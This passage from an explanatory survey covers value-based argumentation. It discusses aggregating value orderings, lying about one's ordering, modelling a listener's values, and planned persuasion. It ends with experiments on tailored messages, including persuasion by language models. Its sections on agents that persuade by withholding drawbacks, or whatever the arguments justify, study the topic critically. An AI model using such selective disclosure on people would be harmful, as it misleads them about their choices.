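- D (infrastructure): Electric cars need too many new charging stations. D attacks A.
- E (infrastructure): The city can build some charging stations. E attacks D.
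- F (economy): The city cannot afford any extra costs. F attacks C, E and G.
- G (environment): Health matters more than the economy, so the city should spend whatever it takes. G attacks F.

| Expert | Value ordering, highest first | Accepts the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | No |
| 2 | Economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | Yes |
| 3 | Fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | Yes |

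The panel combines these orderings with the Borda rule, which gives a value three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The economy gets seven points, fairness five, the environment four and infrastructure two. Under this ordering, F defeats C, which leaves B free to defeat A, so the panel rejects the ban. A majority vote on each attack gives the same result.

Yet two of the three experts would approve the ban. Experts 1 and 3 think that fairness to artisans outweighs the environment, and Experts 1 and 2 think that the city can't afford subsidies. Each view has a majority, so the panel can explain its decision step by step, but only Expert 1 holds both views and agrees with the decision.

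### When the majority goes round in a circle

Voting on attacks can also leave a group with no position. This can happen in the cycle where x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x, if each argument now promotes a different value, which we call by the same letter as the argument.

| Agent | Value ordering, highest first | Attack that fails | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | z on x | x, z |
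| 2 | y, z, x | x on y | x, y |
| 3 | z, x, y | y on z | y, z |

Each agent has a clear position and accepts two arguments. But each of the three attacks fails for only one agent, so a majority upholds every attack. This leaves the group with the complete cycle, in which no argument is acceptable.

If the agents voted on the arguments instead, each argument would get two votes out of three, so the group would accept all three even though they attack one another. Kampik and Nieves's measures all give this group a score of 2/3, but only accepting all three conflicting arguments achieves that score for every agent.

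No value ordering could produce the set of attacks the majority accepts, because x would have to outrank y, y outrank z, and z outrank x. If an attack instead needed all three votes, none would stand, and no ordering could produce that result either. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* proves that no fixed vote threshold always gives a result that some ordering could produce.

Combining the orderings avoids this problem, since the result is always an ordering. In this case, however, the Borda rule gives each value three points, so an arbitrary tie-break decides how the values are ranked.

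The difficulty goes back to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking. Arrow proved that if such a rule keeps any preference that everyone shares, and ranks each pair of options only by how individuals rank that pair, then it must always follow the ranking of one particular person. The aggregation paper shows that the same holds for any rule that combines views about attacks and always gives a result that some ordering explains.

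The Borda rule avoids having a dictator by letting the order of two values depend on where people place the others. As a result, the panel's decision can change even when no expert has changed their mind about any attack. In the diesel case, fairness and infrastructure arguments don't attack each other, so Expert 2's own view is the same whichever of the two values she ranks higher. But if she moves infrastructure above fairness, fairness loses a point and ties with the environment. Ties in this example go to the environment, so B no longer defeats A, and the panel approves the ban.

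This cannot happen if there are only two values, or if every pair of values has at least one attack between an argument promoting one and an argument promoting the other. Otherwise, it can happen under every rule that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

### Misreporting an ordering

Expert 2 wants the ban, so she has a reason to claim that she ranks infrastructure above fairness. The other experts couldn't detect a lie by asking which attacks she thinks succeed, because she would give the same answers whether or not she was lying.

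Lisowski (2018), in *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, studies such misreporting where the decision depends on one argument and each agent wants the group to treat that argument as the agent would. He proves that if voters can gain by lying under some voting rule, agents can also gain by lying when a group uses that rule to combine value orderings. His result covers every rule under which any of three or more options can win, unless one voter always decides the winner, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that voters can gain by lying under all such rules.

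Even giving one agent that power doesn't guarantee honesty. An attack may depend on how the group ranks its third and fourth values, so the other agents can still gain by misreporting how they rank those, whereas in an election only the winner matters. Voting on attacks is no safer if the result must always fit some ordering.

A person deciding alone can also misreport a value ordering. Lisowski imagines a mayor who owns an electric car factory and has no preference between the values in the diesel dispute. She can't justify the ban without a ranking, so she claims to put the environment first and the economy second, which makes A acceptable.

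Agents gain nothing by misreporting their value orderings if the decisive argument has the same status under every ordering, as objectively acceptable and indefensible arguments do. For other arguments, Lisowski suggests voting rules that are hard to manipulate, such as the single transferable vote, which eliminates the least popular option in each round and transfers its votes. Working out a successful lie under this rule is NP-hard, and Lisowski argues that this can prevent manipulation in practice.

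That is doubtful for a small panel, because NP-hardness describes how the work grows as problems get larger. With four values, there are only 24 orderings to report, so Expert 2 could try them all. Her main difficulty would be finding out how the other experts intend to rank the values.

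## How can a speaker exploit what it knows of the listener's value ordering?

Knowing how the listener ranks values helps honest speakers too. Most actions have several true reasons in their favour, and the speaker can lead with the one the listener will accept. In Bench-Capon's game, the challenger declares its preferences, and the defender can hold the challenger to them. Black and Atkinson's agents never state their preferences, so each has to infer what matters to the other from the other's responses.

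### Aiming at the winning value

A speaker can appeal to the value that the listener ranks highest. An argument from that value usually succeeds, because only an objection from the same value can defeat it. Often, though, the speaker has no such argument, and appealing to the listener's second-highest value may be the wrong choice.

Suppose the speaker cares most about its own enjoyment and would enjoy an Italian and a Thai restaurant equally. It can also argue that the Italian restaurant is cheap or that the Thai one is close. The listener ranks health first, then cost, then distance, then the speaker's enjoyment, and knows that the Italian restaurant's food is unhealthy. The speaker has no argument from health, and its argument from cost fails because the listener's objection rests on health, which the listener ranks higher. The argument from distance succeeds because the listener has ruled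 out the Italian restaurant and has no objection to the Thai one. Distance is therefore the listener's winning value, although it ranks third.

A speaker who knew the listener's entire ordering, but not the objection, would have mentioned cost first. The winning value is a better guide to what the speaker should say because it depends on both the ordering and the available arguments. It is also easier to estimate than an ordering, because a listener has at most one winning value. A listener has none only if every argument for an action faces an objection to that action based on a value ranked at least as high as the argument's own.

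### Scoring the listener's values

In Black and Atkinson's recipient value model, the speaker gives each value a score from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that this is the listener's winning value. The scores are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. A speaker that knows nothing about the listener might start with 0.5 for every value. A speaker that has dealt with the listener before can use that experience, and one that expects the listener to think as it does can copy its own ordering.

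When the speaker has several proposals or several objections to choose from, it asserts the one whose value has the highest score. The scores do not change the order in which the speaker considers its moves.

If the speaker argues for an action and the listener does not agree to it, the speaker lowers the score of the value it appealed to. How much it lowers the score depends on what arguments the speaker has left.

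| Unused arguments for an action from the same value? | Unused objections to any action? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Falls by 0.1 |
| Yes | No | Falls by 0.2 |
| No | Yes | Falls by 0.4 |
| No | No | Drops to 0 |

The reductions differ because an argument from the winning value can fail for two reasons. The listener may have a strong objection to the action it supports, in which case the speaker may succeed by using the same value to argue for another action. Or the listener may currently prefer a different action for a higher-ranked reason, and the speaker may know an objection that would rule that action out. Both explanations become less likely as the speaker has fewer unused arguments.

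Black and Atkinson say that when the speaker has neither kind of argument left, the value cannot be the listener's winning value. They overlook arguments that only the listener has. Suppose the speaker's only argument is that the Italian restaurant is cheap. The listener, who ranks health above cost, knows that the Italian food is unhealthy and that the Thai restaurant is cheap too. The listener does not agree to the Italian restaurant, so the speaker sets the score for cost to 0. But cost is the listener's winning value, because it is the reason for choosing the Thai restaurant.

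This error does no harm within the dialogue, because the speaker uses scores only to choose among its remaining arguments, and a value's score drops to 0 only when none of those arguments use it. A reduction of 0.4 can affect the choice between objections, but only the two smaller reductions can change what the speaker proposes next. The larger reductions matter mainly if the speaker keeps its scores for another conversation with the same listener, where a mistaken 0 could mislead it.

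### A picnic or a restaurant

Black and Atkinson illustrate the model with two agents deciding what to do together on Saturday. An activity promotes company if they spend time together, variety if they have not done it recently, distance if it is nearby, and money if it is cheap.

| | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| Value ordering, highest first | Company, distance, variety, money | Money, variety, distance, company |
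| Reasons for a picnic | Company, distance, money | None |
| Reasons for a restaurant | Company | None |
| Reasons against a picnic | None | Variety |
| Reasons against a restaurant | None | Distance |

The speaker starts with scores of 1 for company, 0.9 for distance, and 0.8 for both variety and money. The dialogue runs as follows:

1. The listener opens.
2. The speaker proposes the restaurant for the company, which has the highest score.
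3. The listener ranks distance above company and objects that the restaurant is far away. The speaker could still propose a picnic for the company and has no objections to make, so it lowers the score for company by 0.2, to 0.8.
4. Distance now has the highest score, so the speaker proposes a picnic because it is nearby.
5. The listener ranks variety above distance and objects that they had a picnic recently. The speaker lowers the score for distance.
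6. The speaker says that a picnic is cheap. The listener ranks money above variety and agrees, and then the speaker agrees too.

At step 5, Black and Atkinson lower the score for distance from 0.9 to 0.7. By their own definition it should drop to 0, because the speaker has no other argument from distance and no objections. The discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome, since the speaker cannot appeal to distance again.

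Company and money are also tied at 0.8 when the speaker chooses its argument at step 6, so it could have argued for the picnic on the ground of company instead. The listener ranks variety above company, so it would have rejected this argument and, with nothing left to say, played CLOSE. The speaker could still have mentioned money on its next turn, and they would have agreed on the picnic.

The listener's objections could have broken the tie. They suggest that the listener ranks variety above distance and distance above company, in which case company could not outweigh the objection from variety. The scores don't reflect this ranking because they record only which arguments failed, not the listener's objections to them.

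In the example, the speaker recovers from a bad initial guess. Its initial scores closely follow its own value ordering, which is the reverse of the listener's. Only one of its four arguments can succeed, and it finds that argument on the third or fourth attempt. Choosing at random would take 2.5 attempts on average, and starting with a score of 0.5 for every value and breaking ties at random would take about 2.2.

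### When the speaker is sure to succeed

Black and Atkinson prove that the dialogue ends in agreement under these conditions:

- Both agents would find some action agreeable if they pooled their arguments.
- The speaker finds that action agreeable at some point in the dialogue.
- The speaker knows the listener's winning value, worked out from the pooled arguments, and gives a score of 1 to that value alone.

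The earlier dispute about getting a dog meets the first two conditions, and it would have met the third if Ben had known that Ann's winning value was company. But we can't tell from the result which action the agents will choose, and they may still settle on one that neither would accept with full information, like the dark, noisy flat.

Real speakers will rarely meet the third condition. The pooled arguments include some that only the listener knows, so even a speaker who knows the listener's exact ordering may get the winning value wrong. The scoring rule can also make a correct model incorrect. If the speaker's first argument from the winning value fails because the listener dislikes that particular action, the score falls below 1. Black and Atkinson acknowledge that they have no rule for raising a score, and that experiments could help refine how much scores are reduced.

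The listener's ordering may also change, so what a speaker has learned about it may no longer apply. Bench-Capon notes in *Try To See It My Way* that people may order their values differently from one dispute to the next, "or even during a dispute".

The second condition can fail too. A speaker proposes only actions it finds agreeable, and it may need to hear the listener's arguments before it finds an action agreeable. In that case, knowing the listener's winning value doesn't help.

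### Other reasons for choosing an argument

Speakers usually have aims besides agreement, such as being brief, keeping some information private or avoiding offence. In van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues' *Multi-Criteria Argument Selection In Persuasion Dialogues* (2011), an agent arranges such aims in a tree, with broad aims at the top and measurable criteria at the bottom. For example, an argument counts as more acceptable to the listener if it reuses premises the listener has stated or promotes a value the listener ranks higher.

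Suppose a supporter of a tax rise can reply to an opponent either by denying something the opponent has said or by accepting the opponent's premises and pointing out an exception to the reasoning. Van der Weide and colleagues treat the second reply as less aggressive. The speaker has no evidence that it is less acceptable to the opponent, because neither reply reuses the opponent's premises and the speaker doesn't know which one promotes the value that the opponent ranks higher. The speaker should therefore choose the second reply.

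This method lets a speaker use partial knowledge of the listener's ordering without assigning numerical weights, and makes the choice easy to explain. But sometimes it cannot rank two arguments. Van der Weide and colleagues prove that it always gives an answer if the most important criterion can compare every pair of arguments. The criterion based on the listener's values cannot compare every pair when the speaker knows only part of the ordering. This criterion also favours the argument based on the highest-ranked value that the speaker can appeal to, so in the restaurant example it would pick the failed argument from cost.

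### Arguing in front of an uncertain audience

Sometimes two speakers argue to persuade a third party. *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games* (Grossi and van der Hoek, 2012) gives the examples of two politicians debating in front of a mixed audience and two lawyers arguing before a judge whose reading of the evidence they can't predict. The paper represents this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to different sets of attacks. The same approach can represent uncertainty about the listener's value ordering, because each ordering determines which attacks succeed.

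Suppose Hal's lawyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge ranks life above property, and everyone knows that Carla has plenty of insulin. Hal's justification for taking the insulin succeeds under either ordering, so the lawyer can rely on it. The argument that Hal need not pay succeeds only if the judge ranks life first, so it has a 60% chance, which leaves a 40% chance for the argument that he should pay. If the lawyer were addressing a mixed audience instead of a judge, the same percentages could be the shares of listeners who accept each argument.

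In *Audience-Based Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games* (2013), Grossi and van der Hoek mainly ask whether a debate can still be fair when neither side is sure of the audience. They start from the standard game, in which the two sides take turns attacking each other's latest argument. The proponent can force a win exactly when the original argument deserves acceptance under a chosen standard of proof. They define games that keep this property when the players have only probabilities for what the audience is like.

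### Planning what to reveal

A speaker may be unsure which arguments the listener knows. *Planning for Persuasion* (Black, Coles and Hampson, 2017) uses automated planning software to choose what the speaker says and in what order. The speaker lists the possible opponents, each with its own set of arguments, and assigns each a probability. The software then looks for a fixed sequence of assertions that maximises the total probability of the opponents it is certain to work against, whatever they reply.

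Their example uses abstract arguments, which could stand for a discussion about where to have the picnic:

- a: We should have the picnic by the lake.
- b: It will rain. b attacks a.
- c: The lake will be crowded. c attacks a.
- d: The forecast is for sunshine. d attacks b.
- f: Last week's unexpected storm will keep people away. f attacks c.
- e: The forecasters missed last week's storm, so their forecast is unreliable. e attacks d.

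A listener who does not know e at the start can work it out after hearing f. The speaker thinks there is a 40% chance that the listener has only the objection about rain, a 50% chance that they have only the one about crowds, and a 10% chance that they have both.

| Plan | Listeners it is certain to persuade | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Assert a and d | Those who mention only rain | 0.4 |
| Assert a, d and f together | Those who mention only crowds | 0.5 |
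| Assert a and d, then f only if necessary | Those who mention only rain or only crowds | 0.9 |

The second plan fails against a listener who is worried about rain, because f gives them a reason to distrust the forecast. In the third plan, the speaker uses f only if the listener mentions crowds. No plan is certain to work against a listener with both objections, since the answer to one undermines the answer to the other.

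Black and colleagues tested the method on eleven argument structures with up to 13 arguments, using randomly chosen sets of possible opponents. The best fixed plan had an average guaranteed chance of success between 0.23 and 1, depending mostly on how the arguments attacked each other. On the four structures where opponents could derive up to two new arguments from what they heard, this average fell by 0.13 to 0.19. The actual chance of success may be higher, because an opponent may not find the best reply. Black and colleagues do not claim to model how people persuade each other.

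They consider only fixed sequences because six arguments give 1,081 of these, but about 6 × 10⁵⁷ strategies in which the speaker's next move can depend on the replies. *Generating Policies for Persuasion Dialogues* (Daub, 2018) builds on the fixed sequences to produce plans that respond to the opponent and update the speaker's estimate of what the opponent knows. *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* (Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues) uses the speaker's experience of earlier dialogues to improve the speaker's model of the opponent.

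The planning method doesn't yet exploit differences in value orderings. Its possible opponents differ in the arguments they know or can work out, but it applies the same test of success to all of them. Adapting it would require giving each possible opponent a value ordering and judging success by that ordering. The speaker would then be planning for uncertainty about the listener's values as well as their knowledge.

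### Is it insincere to use reasons one does not share?

The speaker in the Saturday example wants a picnic for the companionship and ranks money last, but persuades the listener by saying that a picnic is cheap. Believing this claim may be enough to make the speaker sincere, as Bench-Capon argued about his own game, although one might object that the claim plays no part in the speaker's own decision.

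The picnic speaker passes this test. It wants the picnic, and a picnic is cheap. Saying so does not imply that the speaker cares much about money. A person in this position who added that they had to be very careful with money would be misleading the listener about themselves, and wanting the picnic would not excuse that.

The political philosopher John Rawls described a similar practice, "reasoning from conjecture", in which someone argues from within another person's religious or moral outlook without sharing it. He thought the speaker should say openly that they do not hold the premises. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman develops the practice as a way to persuade citizens who reject the usual terms of public debate, and defends it against the charge of insincerity. In the formal models, an argument's success depends only on the listener's ordering, so a speaker can say "I don't mind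 what it costs, but you do, and it's cheap" without weakening the argument.

Bench-Capon's reply covers only speakers who believe their claim. Black and Atkinson's strategy meets this condition by letting agents propose only actions they find agreeable. Black and colleagues' planner has no such safeguard and searches for a way to persuade the opponent of a given claim whether or not the arguments justify that claim.

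### Leaving out what would change the listener's mind

A speaker can believe a claim, give only true reasons for it, and still withhold a fact that would make the listener reject it. Ben did this when he proposed the spacious flat to Ann without saying that it was dark. His belief that the flat was a good choice doesn't answer the complaint that he left this out.

Ben had an excuse for not mentioning the darkness, because he didn't know that Ann cared most about light. But under Black and Atkinson's strategy, he would not have mentioned it even if he had known. Knowing the listener's ordering can therefore turn an innocent omission into a deliberate one, which is hard to reconcile with Black and Atkinson's assumption that their agents do not mislead one another.

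In the planning example, withholding information accounts for part of the improvement. The plan that withholds f can persuade a listener who worries only about rain and would reject the picnic site if they knew about last week's storm. This case contributes 0.4 of the plan's 0.9 probability of success. The other 0.5 comes from listeners who worry only about crowds, whom the speaker persuades even after telling them about the storm.

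A speaker could also use its knowledge of the listener to decide what to disclose. Before accepting an agreement, it could check whether it knows any objection that the listener would rank at least as high as the reason for agreeing. The recipient value model is not enough for this, because it estimates only which value will win, not which values rank above it. A speaker without that information would have to mention every drawback it knows.

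How much a speaker should disclose also depends on the setting. In court, each side expects the other to present a one-sided case, and the opposing lawyer has the motive and training to point out what was left out. Two people choosing a flat together have no opposing lawyer, so each relies on the other to mention the drawbacks.

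## Does fitting arguments to people's values persuade them?

In Black and Atkinson's examples, a speaker who finds the right value persuades the listener because the listener is a program that always applies its value ordering. Researchers have tested the same idea on people, using chatbots, political messages and language models. Fitting an argument to its audience made it more persuasive in some tests but not others, and the gain was usually small.

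### Values and concerns

In *Comfort or safety?* (2019), Emmanuel Hadoux and Anthony Hunter built a chatbot that argued for cycling to work. They labelled each argument with the "concerns" it raises or addresses, meaning things that matter to a person, such as health, safety, time or comfort. "Cycling will improve your health" and "Cycling will make you breathe in exhaust fumes" are both about health, although only the first favours cycling.

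Hadoux and Hunter's arguments can each relate to several concerns, unlike Bench-Capon's. Their chatbot uses a person's preferences between concerns only to choose what to say next, much as the speaker does in Black and Atkinson's recipient value model. These preferences never cancel an attack, whereas in Bench-Capon's model they can.

Both approaches need people to agree on what an argument is about. If a speaker thinks an argument appeals to health but the listener thinks it is about safety, knowing the listener's preferences doesn't help. Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots*, tested whether people agree, using reasons that women gave for not exercising more. Other women from the same group (students, mothers, or women without children) then picked one of eight values for each reason.

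On average, 65.9% of them picked the most popular value. Agreement rose to 83% when Chalaguine and colleagues merged six of the values into two broader groups (family, productivity and responsibility; comfort, relaxation and fun). Some of this agreement is due to chance, especially with fewer options. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the three groups of women scored between 0.27 and 0.40 for the eight values, and between 0.42 and 0.52 after merging. Hadoux and Hunter's participants scored 0.53 for eight concerns about cycling. People therefore tend to attach the same value to the same argument, but a speaker who assumed the most popular of the eight values would be wrong about roughly one listener in three.

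Hadoux and Hunter also asked 49 people to compare the concerns two at a time. The answers were clearly not random, but only 22 people had an identifiable top concern or group of concerns. The other 27 gave too many ties, or their preferences were circular, for example putting safety above time, time above comfort and comfort above safety. Hadoux and Hunter suggest that these people may have made a mistake or judged by several criteria at once. The formal models that give every agent a complete ranking can't represent these people.

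### The cycling trial

Asking every user to compare all the concerns would take too long, so the chatbot predicted each user's preferences from their personality and demographic details. It needed 22 comparisons between concerns, and for 17 of them it made the same prediction for everyone, so it mostly used concerns that people in general find important and tailored its choices only slightly to the individual.

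Hadoux and Hunter tried the chatbot on 50 people who did not walk or cycle to work. Another 49 people talked to a version that chose its counterarguments at random.

| | Preference-based chatbot | Random chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in cycling to work rose | 26% | 22% |
| Belief fell | 12% | 24% |
| Average change, on a scale from −5 to 5 | 0.33 | −0.06 |

They report that the difference is statistically significant, but their test allowed for chance only in the second group's results. A standard test that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.27, so the difference could easily be a coincidence. If it is real, the chatbot's main effect was to put fewer people off.

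### Searching for the next argument

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a more advanced system that also took people's beliefs into account. The topic was whether UK universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. Each participant said which side they were on, and the chatbot argued for the other. Participants replied by choosing counterarguments from a menu or saying none of them applied.

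The system used data from separate groups of people. Some rated how far they believed each argument, and others labelled the arguments with concerns such as education, student finances and fairness. A further 110 people ranked the concerns and answered questions about their personality and circumstances. On average, they ranked education first, student well-being second and government finances last. The system could then use their answers to estimate what share of people similar to a new user would rank one concern above another.

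The system chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by the Go program AlphaGo. It repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current point in the dialogue, follow promising moves until reaching a point not yet explored.
2. Add the moves that could come next.
3. Simulate the rest of the dialogue, guessing which counterarguments the user believes and will choose.
4. Score the simulated dialogue and credit the score to the moves that led to it.

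After 1,000 simulations, the system made the move with the best score. It usually replied within five seconds.

The score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how well the system's arguments fit the user's likely concerns. It is low if the system passed over arguments that raise concerns similar people would have cared about more. The second is the user's predicted belief in the system's main claim at the end of the dialogue. Objections lower this belief, and good answers partly restore it. In one of the paper's examples, belief in a claim falls from 0.8 to 0.32 after an objection, then recovers to 0.71 after an answer. A dialogue that scores 0.75 for concerns and 0.8 for belief gets 0.6 overall.

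Hadoux and colleagues compared this system with one that used the same arguments and rules but chose its counterarguments at random.

| | Tailored system (126 people) | Random system (119 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the system's view | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Average change, on a scale from −3 to 3 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The change in belief was statistically significant for the tailored system but not for the random one. Hadoux and colleagues conclude from this that the tailored system is probably better, but that doesn't follow, because two results that hardly differ can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. They report no test of whether one system changed beliefs more than the other, and the averages are only about 0.02 apart on a scale six points long. They also call the gains modest.

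The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The random system left at least one objection unanswered in 19% of its dialogues, compared with 2% for the tailored system. In dialogues where the systems answered every objection, the random system had a slightly larger average change, 0.20 against 0.17. Because the tailored system used beliefs and concerns together, even a clear advantage would not have shown that the concerns mattered.

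Under Dung's theory, the system's claim should be acceptable if the system answers every objection. The dialogues in which it did so also test this theory, and more than a third of the participants in them moved further away from the claim.

### Moral reframing

Psychologists have studied a simpler kind of tailoring called moral reframing, which means defending a policy by appealing to the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's own. Feinberg and Willer (2015) proposed in *From Gulf to Bridge* that political advocates rarely do this, because they naturally argue from their own values.

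Their work builds on research showing that American liberals tend to care more about harm and equality, while conservatives tend to care more about loyalty, authority and purity. In one of their experiments, described by Stanford News (2015), conservatives read arguments for legalising same-sex marriage and were persuaded by one that described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. In Bench-Capon's terms, the speaker argued for the same conclusion but appealed to a different value.

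Later results are less consistent. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* used the technique to try to weaken people's attachment to their own side's candidate in the 2016 US presidential election. It reports supportive results overall, but in the second of its two studies, the crucial interaction, which shows whether liberals and conservatives respond to different arguments, was not significant on two measures and only marginal on the third. Without that interaction, one argument may simply be more persuasive to everyone.

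In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, messages about care and fairness made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported refugees. The messages did not change people's concern about refugee numbers, their views on refugee policy, or what they did to help refugees.

More than 700 studies have tested messages matched to people's motives, including their values and personality. Matching makes messages more persuasive, with an average correlation of about 0.20, so it accounts for around 4% of the variation in responses. The effect tends to be larger for messages matched to the situation than for those matched to lasting differences between people, such as how they rank values.

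The effect also tends to be larger when the matched message is compared with one that conflicts with people's motives. Such comparisons combine the benefit of choosing the right value with the harm of choosing the wrong one. In a preregistered experiment on climate messages with 715 American adults, people did not find a message more effective when its moral frame matched their values, but they found it less effective when the frame clashed with them. A speaker with a good general argument may therefore gain little from learning the listener's value ordering, except knowing which appeals to avoid.

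Even when reframing works, the listener's value ordering may not be the reason. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* points out that conservatives endorse care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity about equally. If their value ordering determined which arguments succeed, arguments from fairness should persuade them about as well as arguments from loyalty. Yet earlier studies set out to show that only arguments from loyalty would persuade them, and the designs of those studies did not settle the question.

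*The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* cites evidence for another explanation: reframed messages work partly because readers think the messages come from their own group. The patriotic argument for same-sex marriage may have persuaded conservatives partly because it sounded like it came from a fellow conservative. If so, it might work less well when it comes from someone they know is liberal.

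Some people are also unwilling to use the technique. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 people, including American liberals, whether they would use a reframed message. Those in favour thought it would be effective, while those against worried about their integrity. The same worry about insincerity arises when a formal agent offers a reason it does not share.

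### Messages tailored by language models

Language models make it easy to write a different message for each reader, but early results on whether this helps were mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT's messages worked better when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no benefit from tailoring messages to demographic details. Few researchers had studied the question, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation.

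Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 outperformed the human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. We can't tell from a comparison with humans how much of this advantage came from tailoring, because GPT-4 also differs from people in how fluently it writes and how much it knows. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing the same model with and without the information.

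Large studies find that tailoring messages adds little benefit over using strong general ones, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about conversations on political issues. Training and prompting a model to be persuasive mattered more than personalisation, and the most persuasive models supplied the most information.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperformed human writers at writing appeals for charitable donations across different levels of personalisation, so their advantage did not depend on tailoring. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The paper suggests this is probably because the human writers in the second study were addressing their own demographic group, while those in the first had to write for several groups.

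Messages with false personalisation did worse than both personalised and generic ones in both studies, which was the most consistent result. As in the climate experiment, a poor match reduced persuasion more reliably than a good match increased it.

Some newer trials can't measure the benefit of tailoring. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), participants give their demographic details and political values, then read arguments on ten political topics. Every model personalises its arguments, and the only general texts are the neutral ones shown to the control group. Researchers can compare differently trained models, but any difference from the control group could come from the argument itself rather than the tailoring.

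In a conversation, a model can adapt to what someone says even without a profile of them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) rated how much several models tailored their messages. GPT's score was nearly the same with a plain prompt (4.15) as with one that called for information (4.12). Comparing conversations with and without a profile therefore shows only what the profile adds, which may be less than the total effect of tailoring.

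Adapting a reply to the conversation may make it more persuasive. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) supports this, as its title indicates, for replies to harmful posts online. But a reply can suit its context without reflecting how the reader ranks values.

People's stated opinions of a persuader can also be a poor guide to its effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which changing a model's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted it, but did not consistently affect whether they donated. Readers may therefore rate a tailored message as more persuasive without changing their minds.

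### Does a value ordering predict which arguments people accept?

Most of these trials tailor messages to a group or a personality type, so they test the formal models only indirectly. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* tests the models more directly, in four experiments with 256 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. The students said which values the arguments promoted, how important those values were, and which arguments they accepted.

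The first two experiments used the four-argument version of Hal and Carla's case, with Martina, a diabetic, in Hal's place. In the first, most students agreed that the argument from saving a life promotes life and that the argument against entering the house promotes property. They disagreed about argument C, that Martina may take the insulin if she replaces it. Bench-Capon assigns C to property, but only one student out of 64 chose property alone. Another 38% chose life alone, 31% chose both and 30% chose neither. A clearer question in the second experiment raised the share choosing property alone to 21%.

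This disagreement affects who should accept that Martina was justified. In Bench-Capon's version, everyone accepts that she was, because C defeats the objection from property under either ordering. If C promotes life instead, a person who ranks property first ignores C's attack, so for them the objection stands and Martina was not justified. A speaker who knew this person's ordering but not how they understood C would wrongly predict their conclusion.

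The researchers then compared two ways of predicting which arguments each student would accept. One applied Bench-Capon's definitions to the values and defeats the student had reported. The other ignored the attacks and predicted that students would accept the arguments promoting their preferred value. Random guessing would be right about half the time, since each argument is either accepted or not.

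| Experiment | Correct predictions using Bench-Capon's framework | Correct predictions using preferred values alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insulin | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| 2. Insulin, with each value rated separately | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| 3. Illegally obtained evidence | 49.1% | 59.8% |

The percentages for the first two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers applied Bench-Capon's framework only to students who had given each argument at most one value. Still, both methods did better than guessing in these experiments, and working through the attacks gave no consistent advantage.

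The framework went wrong in the third experiment. Argument A was that a suspect should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible. Argument B, which attacks A, was that the evidence was obtained illegally and so cannot be used. Under the framework, everyone should accept B because nothing attacks it. Those who rank evidence above legality should also accept A, treating B as a sound objection that A outweighs.

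Only 27% of the students accepted B alone, and 14% accepted both. Of the nine students who identified the values as intended and ranked evidence first, eight accepted only A, whereas Bench-Capon's supporter of higher taxes accepts the opposing argument too. The wording may be partly responsible, because the researchers asked which argument the students would accept "as the winner", and someone could think that B has a point without calling it a winner.

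The fourth experiment tested whether people keep the same value ordering from one case to the next. Students judged two criminal cases with the same pattern of attacks but reversed conclusions about guilt and innocence. About a fifth of them changed how they ranked evidence against legality, mostly by moving between a tie and a preference. The changes tended to favour the more lenient arguments, which suggests some students adjusted their values to suit the verdict they wanted. With only 15 such students, this is weak evidence, but it fits Bench-Capon's view that people may order their values differently in different disputes.

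These experiments support a looser version of the formal assumption. People tend to accept arguments that promote the values they care about most, so a speaker who knows those values can better guess which arguments will persuade them. There is much less evidence that tracing a fixed value ordering through a series of attacks predicts which arguments a person will accept. In a stronger test, researchers would ask each person to rank the values, choose arguments to suit that ranking, and compare their effect with that of the arguments that work best on people in general.

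## How do language models behave when they disagree over values?

Researchers can run thousands of debates between language models and record every change of position, which is much harder with people. Unlike the agents in the formal work, the models don't have a known value ordering. Most tests give them a contested case and track which models change their verdict.

### Assigning blame in everyday disputes

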